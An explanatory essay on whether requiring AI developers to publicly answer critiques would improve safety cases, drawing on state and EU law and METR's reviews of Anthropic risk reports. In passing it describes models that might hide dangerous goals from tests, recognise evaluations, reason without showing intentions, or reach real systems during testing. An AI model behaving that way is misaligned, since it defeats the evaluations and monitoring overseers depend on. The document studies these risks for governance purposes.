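# Whether mandatory public answers to critiques improve AI safety cases

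## Safety cases, critiques and what a duty to answer would add

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish documents in which they argue that those systems are safe enough to use. Researchers, non-profit groups and government scientists read these documents and object, for example, that a test was too easy, a threshold has no justification or a conclusion does not follow from the evidence. The company decides for itself whether to rewrite the passage, reply or do nothing.

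A duty to answer is a binding requirement to publish reasons for accepting or rejecting a critique, meaning a specific outside objection to a claim, inference, omission or piece of evidence in a safety document. Developers under this duty could not ignore a critique. US federal agencies already have a similar duty to people who comment on their proposed rules. The argument for extending it to AI developers is that they would check their arguments more carefully if they had to answer in public, while the argument against is that they would hire people who are good at writing answers.

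### Frameworks, safety cases and risk reports

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. It usually names some dangerous capabilities, such as helping a person make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It usually also explains how the developer will measure these capabilities and lists the extra protections that a model above the threshold would need. One framework covers all of a developer's most capable models, known as frontier models.

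*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that one system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The practice comes from industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies used to show that a design was safe by following rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that following rules did not push anyone to examine the safety of the whole system. With a safety case, the system is considered unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. Normally the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether to go ahead.

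A developer can base a safety case on its framework by showing that a model stays below every threshold. Buhl and colleagues argue that the developer must also show that staying below the thresholds keeps the risk acceptable. Without that second argument, a company could base its safety case on full compliance with a bad policy.

A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer argues how much risk its current models pose. It resembles a safety case in form, but it covers everything the developer is running at a given date rather than supporting one decision about one system. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes risk reports, and outside bodies have reviewed some of them. State law in the US requires a similar but confidential document. Large developers must regularly send a state office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from their own internal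 use of their models.

### A small safety case and one critique of it

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an AI assistant that anyone with a free account can use. Its argument is that the assistant is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if it tried. A cut-down version, with invented test scores, looks like this:

- Claim: the assistant has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more.
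- Sub-claim A: the developer's list of capability "red lines" includes every capability that could lead to such an event. Evidence: a risk identification report and consultations with outside experts.
- Sub-claim B: the assistant crosses none of the red lines. Evidence: it answered 30% of a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions correctly, while specialists answered 70%.
- Sub-claim C: it will stay below the red lines after a year of better prompting and better surrounding software. Evidence: an extrapolation of past improvements.

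Suppose a biologist outside the company points out that the testers switched off web search, which real users will have. The biologist is objecting to the inference from the 30% score to sub-claim B, because a low score without search does not show that the assistant would score low with it. The biologist does not dispute the score itself, and sub-claim B may still be true.

Some arithmetic shows how much can hang on one such step. Say the developer is 95% confident in each sub-claim. The chance that at least one of them is false is then at most 5% + 5% + 5%, or 15%. Call that chance q, and let r be the yearly chance of a disaster if a sub-claim does turn out false. Then

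yearly risk ≤ 10⁻⁷ + q × r

If r is one in 10,000, the bound is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, or 150 times the developer's own limit. If the biologist's point cuts confidence in sub-claim B to 70%, q rises to as much as 40% and the bound to 4 × 10⁻⁵. Nearly all of this risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong, so criticism of single inferences is valuable. The result also suggests that this kind of evidence could never support a figure as small as one in ten million, and a good critic would point that out too.

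The developer can respond honestly by rerunning the test with search on, removing search from the product, lowering its stated confidence, delaying the release, or explaining why search makes no difference to these questions. It can also change only the wording, from "the assistant cannot help with this" to "the assistant is unlikely to help with this".

### What the law requires in December 2026

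Several legal duties resemble a duty to answer. A duty to publish requires a developer to release a document to the public, and a duty to justify changes requires it to explain its own edits. A legal audit requirement makes the developer open its files to an outsider, who then writes a report. Under a duty to answer, an outsider chooses the subject, and the developer or regulator must publicly give reasons on it.

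Three US states have passed laws on frontier AI developers. All three laws put their main duties on "large" developers, meaning those that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
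| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a justification for material changes | Within 30 days | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Publish answers to outside critiques | No | No | No |
| Largest penalty for breaking the publication duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

California came first with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which requires a large developer to publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and how far third-party evaluators were involved. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

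The duty to justify applies only when a developer decides to change something, so it does not require the developer to answer every critique. If a critic shows that a threshold is far too high, the developer must explain its decision if it lowers the threshold, but not if it leaves the threshold unchanged. The public therefore gets no reasons when a company rejects a serious objection, which is when it would most want them.

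Two other provisions of SB 53 bear on outside criticism. The transparency report must give people a way to contact the developer, but the developer does not have to reply. The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state Attorney General can sue for the penalties, so a critic who thinks a published claim is false can do little more than write to that office. A weak inference is also rarely a false statement. The biologist in the example could show that the safety case's conclusion did not follow even though every sentence in it was true.

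The closest thing to a duty to answer in California's Act covers reports from company insiders. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for employees whose jobs include managing the risk of critical safety incidents. If an employee uses it to report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the Act, the company must give them monthly updates on the investigation and its response. Every quarter, the company must also show these reports and its responses to its officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses. The process is internal, and the updates may not tell the employee why the company acted as it did.

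New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of California's duties to publish and to justify changes. Developers must name contact people, but these contacts only have to handle inquiries from government bodies, and the Act gives private citizens no right to sue. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that negotiators dropped both third-party audits and whistleblower protections, so the law lacks even an internal channel for raising concerns. Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

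New York, unlike California, has a possible route to requiring published answers to critics. The New York State Senate text lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The text's examples are information after an incident, plans for sharing protocols, and the delivery of frameworks to the office. They don't include published answers to critics, but the list is not exhaustive, and a determined office might try to add them.

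Illinois went further than either state by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to the California State Assembly's *SB 53* analysis, an earlier version of California's bill would have required annual audits from 2030, which would have given a young auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted law doesn't require audits.

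Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor sees unredacted material and may not have a financial interest in the developer or accept a fee that depends on the result. The auditor's report must describe any material deviation from the law's requirements, explain the rationale for it, and include any recommendations for better compliance. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, but it does not have to say whether it accepts the recommendations.

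The Illinois auditor also has a narrower job than a critic. The auditor checks whether the framework covers the listed topics, whether the developer follows it, and whether internal controls exist. An auditor could confirm all of this for the example above and never ask whether a test without web search supports sub-claim B.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors verify developers' safety claims directly, with deep access to non-public information, because outsiders cannot judge those claims from published documents alone. Developers would have structured opportunities to correct factual errors before auditors reach their conclusions. They could use this right of reply when it would help them and otherwise stay silent, but a duty to answer would remove that choice.

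In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Act imposes obligations on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission enforces them through its AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026 and include requesting information, accessing models and ordering recalls. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

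The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written by independent experts whom the European Commission appointed, is a guide to complying with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is for the makers of models that pose systemic risk. Companies that sign commit to creating, implementing and updating a safety framework, according to the copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute. Because the Code is voluntary, any commitment it contained about answering critics would bind only the companies that signed.

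The Act creates one formal route for criticism. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, a scientific panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level. The Commission appointed this panel of up to 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of the panel to vote for an alert and the panel to give reasons for it.

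Under Article 90, critics must give reasons for an alert, and the Commission "may" then use its powers to assess the matter but does not have to. If it investigates, the developer may have to give it information, but that is different from publishing reasons for outsiders. A university researcher with the same objection has no right to issue an alert.

### The five parts of a duty to answer

A requirement that developers respond to criticism is too vague to enforce on its own. A workable duty has to specify five things, and two duties that specify them differently can have little in common.

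1. Which critiques trigger it. A rule that covers every email would bury the developer. A rule that covers only critiques from an approved list of reviewers would miss the biologist.
2. Who must answer. This could be the company that wrote the document or the public body that relies on it, and within a company it could be the safety team, the lawyers or a named executive.
3. What the answer must contain. It could be an acknowledgement, a statement of what the company did, or reasons that meet the specific objection. Only reasons let a reader check whether a rejection was sound.
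4. When it is due. An answer that arrives before release can still affect the release. One that arrives a year later may concern a model that nobody uses any more.
5. Who judges the answer, and what follows if it is inadequate. A court, a regulator, an auditor or a panel could do the judging. If nobody does, "we considered this and disagree" will satisfy the duty every time.

California's internal channel shows that a legislature can write a workable duty to answer, with a trigger, a deadline and a remedy. When an employee who works on serious risks makes a good-faith report, the large developer must answer every month with the state of its investigation and the actions it has taken. Directors see the exchange, and an employee can go to court over a violation. The law does not require the developer to give reasons, publish its answers or respond to anyone outside the company.

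Timing is a particular problem in AI. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. They want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them fail. Answers to critiques can become outdated in the same way. If the developer replies that search makes no difference because the model uses it badly, the next update may make that reply false, and a duty that ends with the first answer would not require the developer to correct it.

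The effect of a duty to answer depends heavily on whether it binds developers or regulators. The developer knows most about the system and can fix the flaw, but it also has a financial stake in the release. A regulator has less information and usually a smaller commercial stake, but others can challenge its decisions, and a court can send a poorly explained decision back to it.

A duty on regulators to answer critiques also requires a regulatory decision for them to defend. None of the three state laws requires an official to approve a safety case before a release, so a state office would usually have no such decision to defend. New York's office would have one if it used its rulemaking power. In the EU, the most obvious example is a decision by the Commission not to act on an alert. The duty could also apply to both developers and regulators, with the developer answering the technical objection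 and the regulator explaining why it found that answer good enough.

### What would count as better

Four measures can show whether a duty to answer improves safety documents. The first three apply to the document, and the last applies to what people do with it.

A better safety case has fewer unsupported inferences. An inference is unsupported if a competent reader can accept the evidence and still reasonably reject the conclusion. For example, the step from "30% without search" to "below the red line" is unsupported.

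A new test with search switched on is more relevant evidence than forty more pages of results from the old test, because only the new test bears directly on the disputed step.

A developer should state each finding with as much confidence as the evidence supports. Overconfidence is the more familiar mistake, but hedging every sentence is also a mistake, because a board then cannot tell the well-supported findings from the weak ones.

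A safer decision about the system. The developer might delay the release, remove a feature, restrict who gets access or add monitoring.

A safer decision is the ultimate goal and the hardest of the four to observe. Catastrophes are rare, so a year without one reveals little about whether a decision was wise. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, even in industries that have used them for decades, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. They also report that some critics think safety cases give false assurance, because writing an adequate one and reviewing it well are very difficult. If those critics are right, a duty to answer could make things worse by making safety cases more persuasive to readers who already trust them too much. The quality of the argument is therefore a proxy for safety, and it is useful only where a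 better argument would change what decision-makers do.

A developer can therefore change a safety case without improving it. The developer in the example can delete the sentence about laboratory questions, which leaves one fewer unsupported inference but also gives readers less reason to believe the main claim. A fair count of unsupported inferences has to hold that claim fixed. The developer can also replace "cannot" with "unlikely", which may bring its confidence closer to the evidence, and still release the same product on the same day with search switched on. Or it can add a long appendix that doesn't address the biologist's point. Anyone who measured success by the number of edits would count all three changes as improvements.

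Developers also revise safety cases when they have a new model, a new test or a new law to comply with, so comparing last year's version with this year's cannot by itself show that criticism caused an improvement. Better evidence would come from tracing a particular change to a particular objection, then checking whether the change repaired the inference the critic had disputed.

Leaving the text unchanged can also be the right result. Suppose the developer reruns the test with search on, the score moves from 30% to 31%, and the developer publishes that result as its reason for rejecting the critique. The original claim stays the same, but the step to sub-claim B now has support that it lacked.

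## What changed when outsiders reviewed AI risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. In three cases it published how many objections it dropped after Anthropic replied or revised the text, and in two of those it listed each dropped objection. No law required Anthropic to answer METR, so these cases show how a willing company responds to criticism.

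### The review of the Opus 4.6 report

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a report on the sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6. Sabotage here means actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as tampering with safety research. Anthropic judged the risk to be "very low but not negligible", and supported that judgement with four general claims:

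1. Anthropic's training methods are relatively unlikely to give a model dangerous goals that it pursues consistently.
2. Anthropic's tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests.
4. Opus 4.6 is too limited at hidden reasoning and long, complex plans to do ambitious harm under Anthropic's safeguards.

Claim 2 is only as strong as claim 3. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 5% chance of having dangerous goals before testing, that the tests catch such a model with probability d, and that a harmless model always passes. After a clean result, the chance of dangerous goals is

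0.05 × (1 − d) ÷ [0.05 × (1 − d) + 0.95]

The chance falls to about 0.5% if d is 90%, but only to about 3.6% if d is 30%, in which case Anthropic has learned rather little from the clean result.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) mainly objects, in effect, that d might be low. Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. METR thought Anthropic had not studied in enough depth how often this happened with Opus 4.6 or how it affected the model's behaviour. METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself.

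METR received an unredacted copy of the report on 11 February and asked for clarification or further information on more than two dozen points. It sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic sent back a revised report on 3 March. METR then reviewed the revised text and released both reviews, so readers can compare them objection by objection.

METR graded each objection as "minor", "significant" or "critical". A minor objection is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, a significant one raises meaningful doubt about a claim without affecting that conclusion, and a critical one is likely to affect it. METR graded no objections as critical. Its first review contains eight significant objections and 15 minor ones. After the revision, METR dropped two significant and six minor objections, leaving six significant and nine minor. In the second review, METR also moved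 from "mostly agree" to "agree" on claim 1 but remained "uncertain" about claim 3.

### What it took to meet each objection

METR listed the objections it dropped but did not describe what Anthropic wrote in response to each one. Judging from the objections, a good answer to some would have required only clearer wording, a disclosure or a fuller argument, while others would have required new tests or further data analysis.

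| | Dropped after the revision | Still there after the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Words could meet it | 2 significant, 6 minor | 1 significant, 4 minor |
| It needed new tests or analysis | None | 5 significant, 5 minor |

This sorting is a matter of judgement, and someone who did it without knowing the outcome might move two or three entries. A company can also meet almost any objection by withdrawing the claim. Even so, the difference between eight of 13 and none of ten is large.

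METR dropped two significant objections. The first was about Anthropic's focus on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR objected that dangerous goals could also arise in earlier stages. In the second, METR asked Anthropic to specify which capabilities a model would need for sabotage, preferably as testable claims. Several of the minor objections it dropped were similar. Twice METR quoted a sentence and complained that Anthropic gave no reasoning for it, and once it asked Anthropic to separate two claims made in one sentence.

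The significant objections that needed new work were mostly about whether the tests could detect bad behaviour. METR wanted evidence about evaluation awareness and wanted Anthropic to measure directly how well the model could reason without showing its work. Six days is enough time to write several paragraphs but rarely enough to design, run and interpret a new experiment, so the timetable may explain much of the pattern. A duty to answer by a short deadline would probably produce the same mixture, unless it also required the developer to supply the missing results later.

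A lack of time does not explain the five remaining objections that Anthropic could have met by changing the report's text. The significant one concerned the list of assumptions that must stay true for the report's conclusion to cover future models. METR wanted Anthropic to add that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, because another company might have weaker safeguards. Anthropic had included this assumption in its 2025 report, and restoring it would have taken about a sentence, but METR found it missing on 3 March. Anthropic may have had a good reason for leaving it out, but it had no obligation to publish one. A duty to answer would have made the most obvious difference here.

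The revision improved the report on one of the four measures of quality by leaving fewer unsupported inferences, but it did little to make the evidence more relevant. Nothing in METR's reviews indicates that the process changed a decision about the model, which had been in public use for weeks. METR counted those weeks without a major incident as a reason to accept the conclusion. Readers of the public report may also have gained less than the comparison suggests, because METR reviewed a revised copy that Anthropic had sent it. METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to update the public version to match in content, though not necessarily in wording.

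### Answers that stayed private

METR marked three further objections as resolved by private correspondence, which also led it to lower another from significant to minor. One of the three concerned Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. METR wanted to know why and withdrew the objection after Anthropic told it something about the cause, but readers do not learn what Anthropic said.

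In the other two cases METR published the substance of the reply. For example, METR had asked for the model's score on a test that Anthropic had dismissed as uninformative, and Anthropic confirmed that the score was low. Anthropic then added information to the 3 March report, and METR deleted the entry. This is close to what a duty to answer would require, because the objection, the reply and the correction are all on record, although METR published most of that record.

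Anthropic also disclosed in its private replies that one of its experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report had problems nobody had caught. Anthropic might have been less frank if it had known that every reply would be public.

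In this pilot, Anthropic could veto the publication of METR's reviews and redact confidential details. It did not use the veto. METR reworded one minor objection to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's, and it reports no other redactions. METR was free to tell people that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide.

### A survey of sixteen employees

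One minor objection that remained in March later proved more serious. Anthropic had surveyed 16 staff members and reported that none believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. METR pointed out that five had first given less reassuring answers, and that Anthropic had then followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them to change their minds.

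Anthropic also used this survey in its company-wide *Risk Report* (February 2026), which it plans to publish every three to six months. One section covers the risk from AI models that automate research and development (R&D) in fields where very fast progress could be dangerous. Anthropic judged this risk very low because Opus 4.6 was far from being able to automate such work fully. It relied mainly on the survey because the model scored too high on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work for them to show its limits.

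METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found the section's evidence inadequate. METR began the review on 6 March and shared two versions with Anthropic on 27 April. The evidence included a survey of 16 people in which the most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%, they would have given the same answer as if they had all put it at 0.1%, so the result cannot support the claim that the risk is very low.

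METR also found the survey's wording slanted, because it asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic had questioned only the respondents whose answers implied higher risk, though METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard. METR also doubted that employees could judge these things accurately, because its own controlled trials with software developers had made it sceptical of people's reports about how AI affects their work.

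Two more of METR's objections would have applied even to a perfect survey. Anthropic had treated AI research as an early warning for other dangerous fields without arguing that AI research would be automated first. Anthropic had also ruled out only full automation, and METR replied that AI models could speed up research dramatically by doing all the engineering and experiments while humans still chose the direction.

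METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without a credible report that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's original evidence.

A rule that made companies answer only critics who reject a report's conclusion would therefore not have covered any of these objections. They still matter, because a company that reaches the right conclusion by a weak method may use that method again on a more capable model.

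During this second review, METR learned that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had decided that this person "was clearly answering something different", but still reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. According to METR, an accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer directly. METR had missed this in its earlier review, where it wrote that all five had changed their answers, and it found the mistake only because it returned to the same evidence and kept asking questions.

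In its updated review, METR dropped two objections: a significant one about the miscount, and a minor one about Anthropic leaving out the word "modest" when it described the improvements that the survey asked about. METR expected Anthropic to correct the text but had not yet seen a correction. Both corrections need only a few words. Answering most of the four significant and three minor objections that remained would require a better survey, another kind of evidence or a new argument.

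### The 2025 pilot and what happened to its advice

METR and Anthropic had more time for their first review of this kind. Anthropic shared a draft report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 on 20 August 2025, and METR assessed the version it received on 26 October. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that an earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones. Anthropic may have fixed more issues than these totals suggest, because some of the final objections were new.

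Anthropic also corrected a factual claim because of a question from METR. METR had asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions in its reasoning. Such penalties could teach a model to leave those intentions out, which would make its written reasoning weaker evidence that it had none. Anthropic first replied that this training pressure was negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that it might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

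That exchange led Anthropic to re-examine its evidence and change its view, not just the report's wording. METR also tried to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It managed only one interview and found no substantial inconsistency.

Some of METR's advice from October 2025 came up again when it reviewed the Opus 4.6 report a few months later.

| METR's advice in October 2025 | METR's view in February and March 2026 |
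|---|---|
| Find ways to set an upper limit on what models can do in very long tasks | Very limited evidence, mainly a survey of 16 employees |
| Make more predictions about performance in advance | Too few predictions that a test could prove wrong |
| Test whether models can tell tests from real use | Anthropic should investigate evaluation awareness and its effects |
| Measure how well monitoring works | Anthropic should put its monitoring through adversarial tests |

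Anthropic may have been working on all four, since a few months is a short time to build new tests. But it had no obligation to report its progress, so an outsider could not tell slow work from a decision to reject the advice. METR saw movement sooner on another piece of its original advice, which was to avoid unnecessary training pressure on models' reasoning. By October 2025, Anthropic had suggested steps in that direction for future models.

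The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on evaluations of its automated monitoring. Its list of limitations includes the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes. Both fit METR's advice, but the February edition already had a section on evaluation awareness, and Anthropic may have had its own reasons for the changes. Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report covered newer models by then, so the higher estimate cannot be attributed to criticism alone.

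METR has reviewed two sections of that edition. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal report, and Anthropic again had a veto. In response to Anthropic's feedback, METR made small clarifications to its review and improved some of its methodology, but kept its conclusions.

The other review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), went further into disputed questions. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

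METR did this review as part of a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, a possibility METR had said the February argument overlooked. Readers can check less of the reasoning this time. For the Opus 4.6 report, METR said that redacted information had little influence on its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk and list important evidence that it could not discuss. If Anthropic had to answer a critique of this assessment in public, it could give its conclusion but might have to withhold much of the supporting evidence.

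### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic sets out the terms for external review in its voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic says there that it will work toward regular public reviews, but it commits to a full one only when a risk report meets two conditions:

- The report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also covers a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation.
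- The public version leaves out so much important information that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with it.

Anthropic's own staff apply both tests. Disagreements like the one over the early warning threshold therefore matter for external review, because a company that underestimates a model's abilities could also conclude that it does not need a reviewer. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing Anthropic, can also ask for a public or private review. It had not done so for the August report when thezvi (2026) discussed that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and he thought it should at least do so next time.

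In a full review, Anthropic sends the reviewer the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public commentary within 30 days of the reviewer receiving it. The reviewer must cover the information provided, the quality of the reasoning, any disagreements, ways to reduce risk and the choice of redactions. Reviewers may publish anything except confidential information.

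The 30-day limit applies to the reviewer, while Anthropic sets no deadline for its own reply and does not commit to publishing one. It says only that it expects to "invest some time in answering follow-up questions" from reviewers. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve a report before the board receives it, so a review on this timetable would normally arrive after their decision. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing external reviews before the board's own review.

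In each new risk report, Anthropic must discuss changes in its protections and any goals it missed, but it does not have to say what it did about the last reviewer's objections. A third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but this check doesn't cover responses to objections because the policy has no procedure for them. A short addition could fill this gap, such as a table in each report listing earlier objections and Anthropic's response to each.

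### Answers to other critics, and other developers

Anthropic has sometimes answered outsiders in public without a formal review. Readers of version 3.0 of its policy noticed two unclear passages, and about five weeks later the company published clearer wording with an explanation. One change clarified whether a "doubling" referred to the pace of AI progress or to the productivity of researchers. The other stated explicitly that Anthropic could pause development even when the policy did not require it. Anthropic said neither change significantly altered the substance.

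The July version contains a fuller answer. People had asked whether a model would cross the threshold if AI progress was steady or slowing but would have been much slower without AI tools. Anthropic said no, reasoning that there could then be a strong argument for expecting the trend to continue rather than accelerate. Because Anthropic stated its reason, critics can dispute it. The answer also shows that a developer can respond to a question by confirming a less cautious reading of its own rule. In both cases, Anthropic chose which questions to mention.

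Critics can use a company's written answer to raise further criticisms, as happened in a dispute over security incidents. The office of US Representative Greg Casar sent Anthropic questions about incidents in which its models reached real systems during testing. Rep. Casar's office (2026) drew on the company's reply in a follow-up letter, noting that by Anthropic's own account the earliest incident had gone undetected for roughly three months. The office also noted that Anthropic had started to review its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter concerns incidents rather than a safety document, but the same thing could happen with a risk report, because critics can check the dates and reasons a company gives.

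Much less of this evidence concerns other developers. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it used a similar list of assumptions with OpenAI. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in the pilot that produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR wrote that report itself, so it doesn't show how a company's own risk report changed after review.

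Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI would require the same kind of record for each company, with the objections, their dates and the text before and after. METR's reviews cannot show whether the other companies usually answer critics, revise without comment or do nothing. They also cannot show whether California's SB 53 has changed how any developer treats critics, because Anthropic took part voluntarily.

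Even for Anthropic, it is hard to tell how much of the revision METR's criticism caused. Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the 2025 report at the same time as METR. Anthropic (2025) says it made further edits in response to "the reviews", and its own staff may have prompted some of those edits. Anthropic revised no similar report without an outside reviewer, so nobody knows how many weak passages it would have fixed anyway. METR also decided for itself when Anthropic had resolved an objection, and another reviewer might have been stricter or more lenient.

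Anthropic invited these reviews, answered dozens of questions and allowed METR to publish unflattering findings. A company forced to answer critics might put the same effort into defending its report, and METR's record contains no such case.

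## How having to give reasons affects the person deciding

Psychologists and legal scholars have tested when a demand for reasons makes people think harder and when it makes them defend what they have already said. Most of their subjects worked alone for a few minutes, in conditions very different from those of a company writing a safety case. The clearest results concern people who want the right answer and give their real reasons, not people who choose reasons because they will pass review.

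### Why giving reasons might help

Writing can expose a gap that the writer had not noticed. Some American judges say an opinion "won't write" when they try to set out the reasoning for a result and find that it doesn't hold together. The appeals judge Richard Posner thought that putting an argument on paper makes the writer wonder how an audience would react, and that a judge who leaves the writing to someone else loses this benefit. If the developer in the earlier example had to explain why a 30% score without web search showed that the assistant was safe with web search, it might notice that it had no explanation.

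A person who expects questions may also look for objections in advance, which psychologists call pre-emptive self-criticism. The developer might then turn search on before the biologist complains.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer described a further effect in *Giving Reasons* (1995). A reason is usually more general than the decision it supports, so anyone who gives one is committed, at least provisionally, to treating later cases the same way. Suppose the developer replies that search makes no difference because laboratory troubleshooting depends on skills that nobody can look up. That reason also applies to the next model, and if that model's score rises sharply with search on, critics can quote the old answer. A careful developer would therefore check the reason against more cases before publishing it, though one wary of that commitment might just give a narrower reason.

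Scholars have argued for this last effect more than they have measured it. In *Putting Agency Reason-Giving to the Test*, the legal scholar Kevin Stack calls for research on how much the reasons officials give later constrain them.

### When accountability improves thinking

In this research, accountability means expecting to have to justify one's judgement to someone. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews experiments on when accountability reduces biases, has no effect or makes them worse. Philip Tetlock told Beck (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He said it helps when people learn before deciding that they will have to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know, and when they don't feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

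Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) provide the main evidence on timing in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*. They randomly assigned 325 people to eight groups and asked their views on four disputed policies, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants expected their answers to be completely confidential. Others expected to defend their opinions in a recorded conversation with a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they did not know. Half wrote down their thoughts before marking their positions on a scale, and the other half afterwards.

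Two coders then scored the thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity. A score of 1 meant the writer saw only one side, 3 meant they recognised competing considerations, and higher scores meant they also related those considerations to each other.

| Expected audience | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
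| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

An audience with unknown views raised complexity by about half a point when people wrote before taking a position, and lowered it by a quarter of a point when they had already taken one. Judging from the test statistics, each difference was around 0.8 or 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. But the highest-scoring group averaged only about 2, a score that coders gave for little more than a qualification or an admission of uncertainty.

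Taking a position simplified people's thoughts only when they expected to defend it in a conversation. They had known about the conversation from the start, but this did not prevent the effect. Tetlock and colleagues call this defensive bolstering, in which people spend their effort on finding reasons why they are right.

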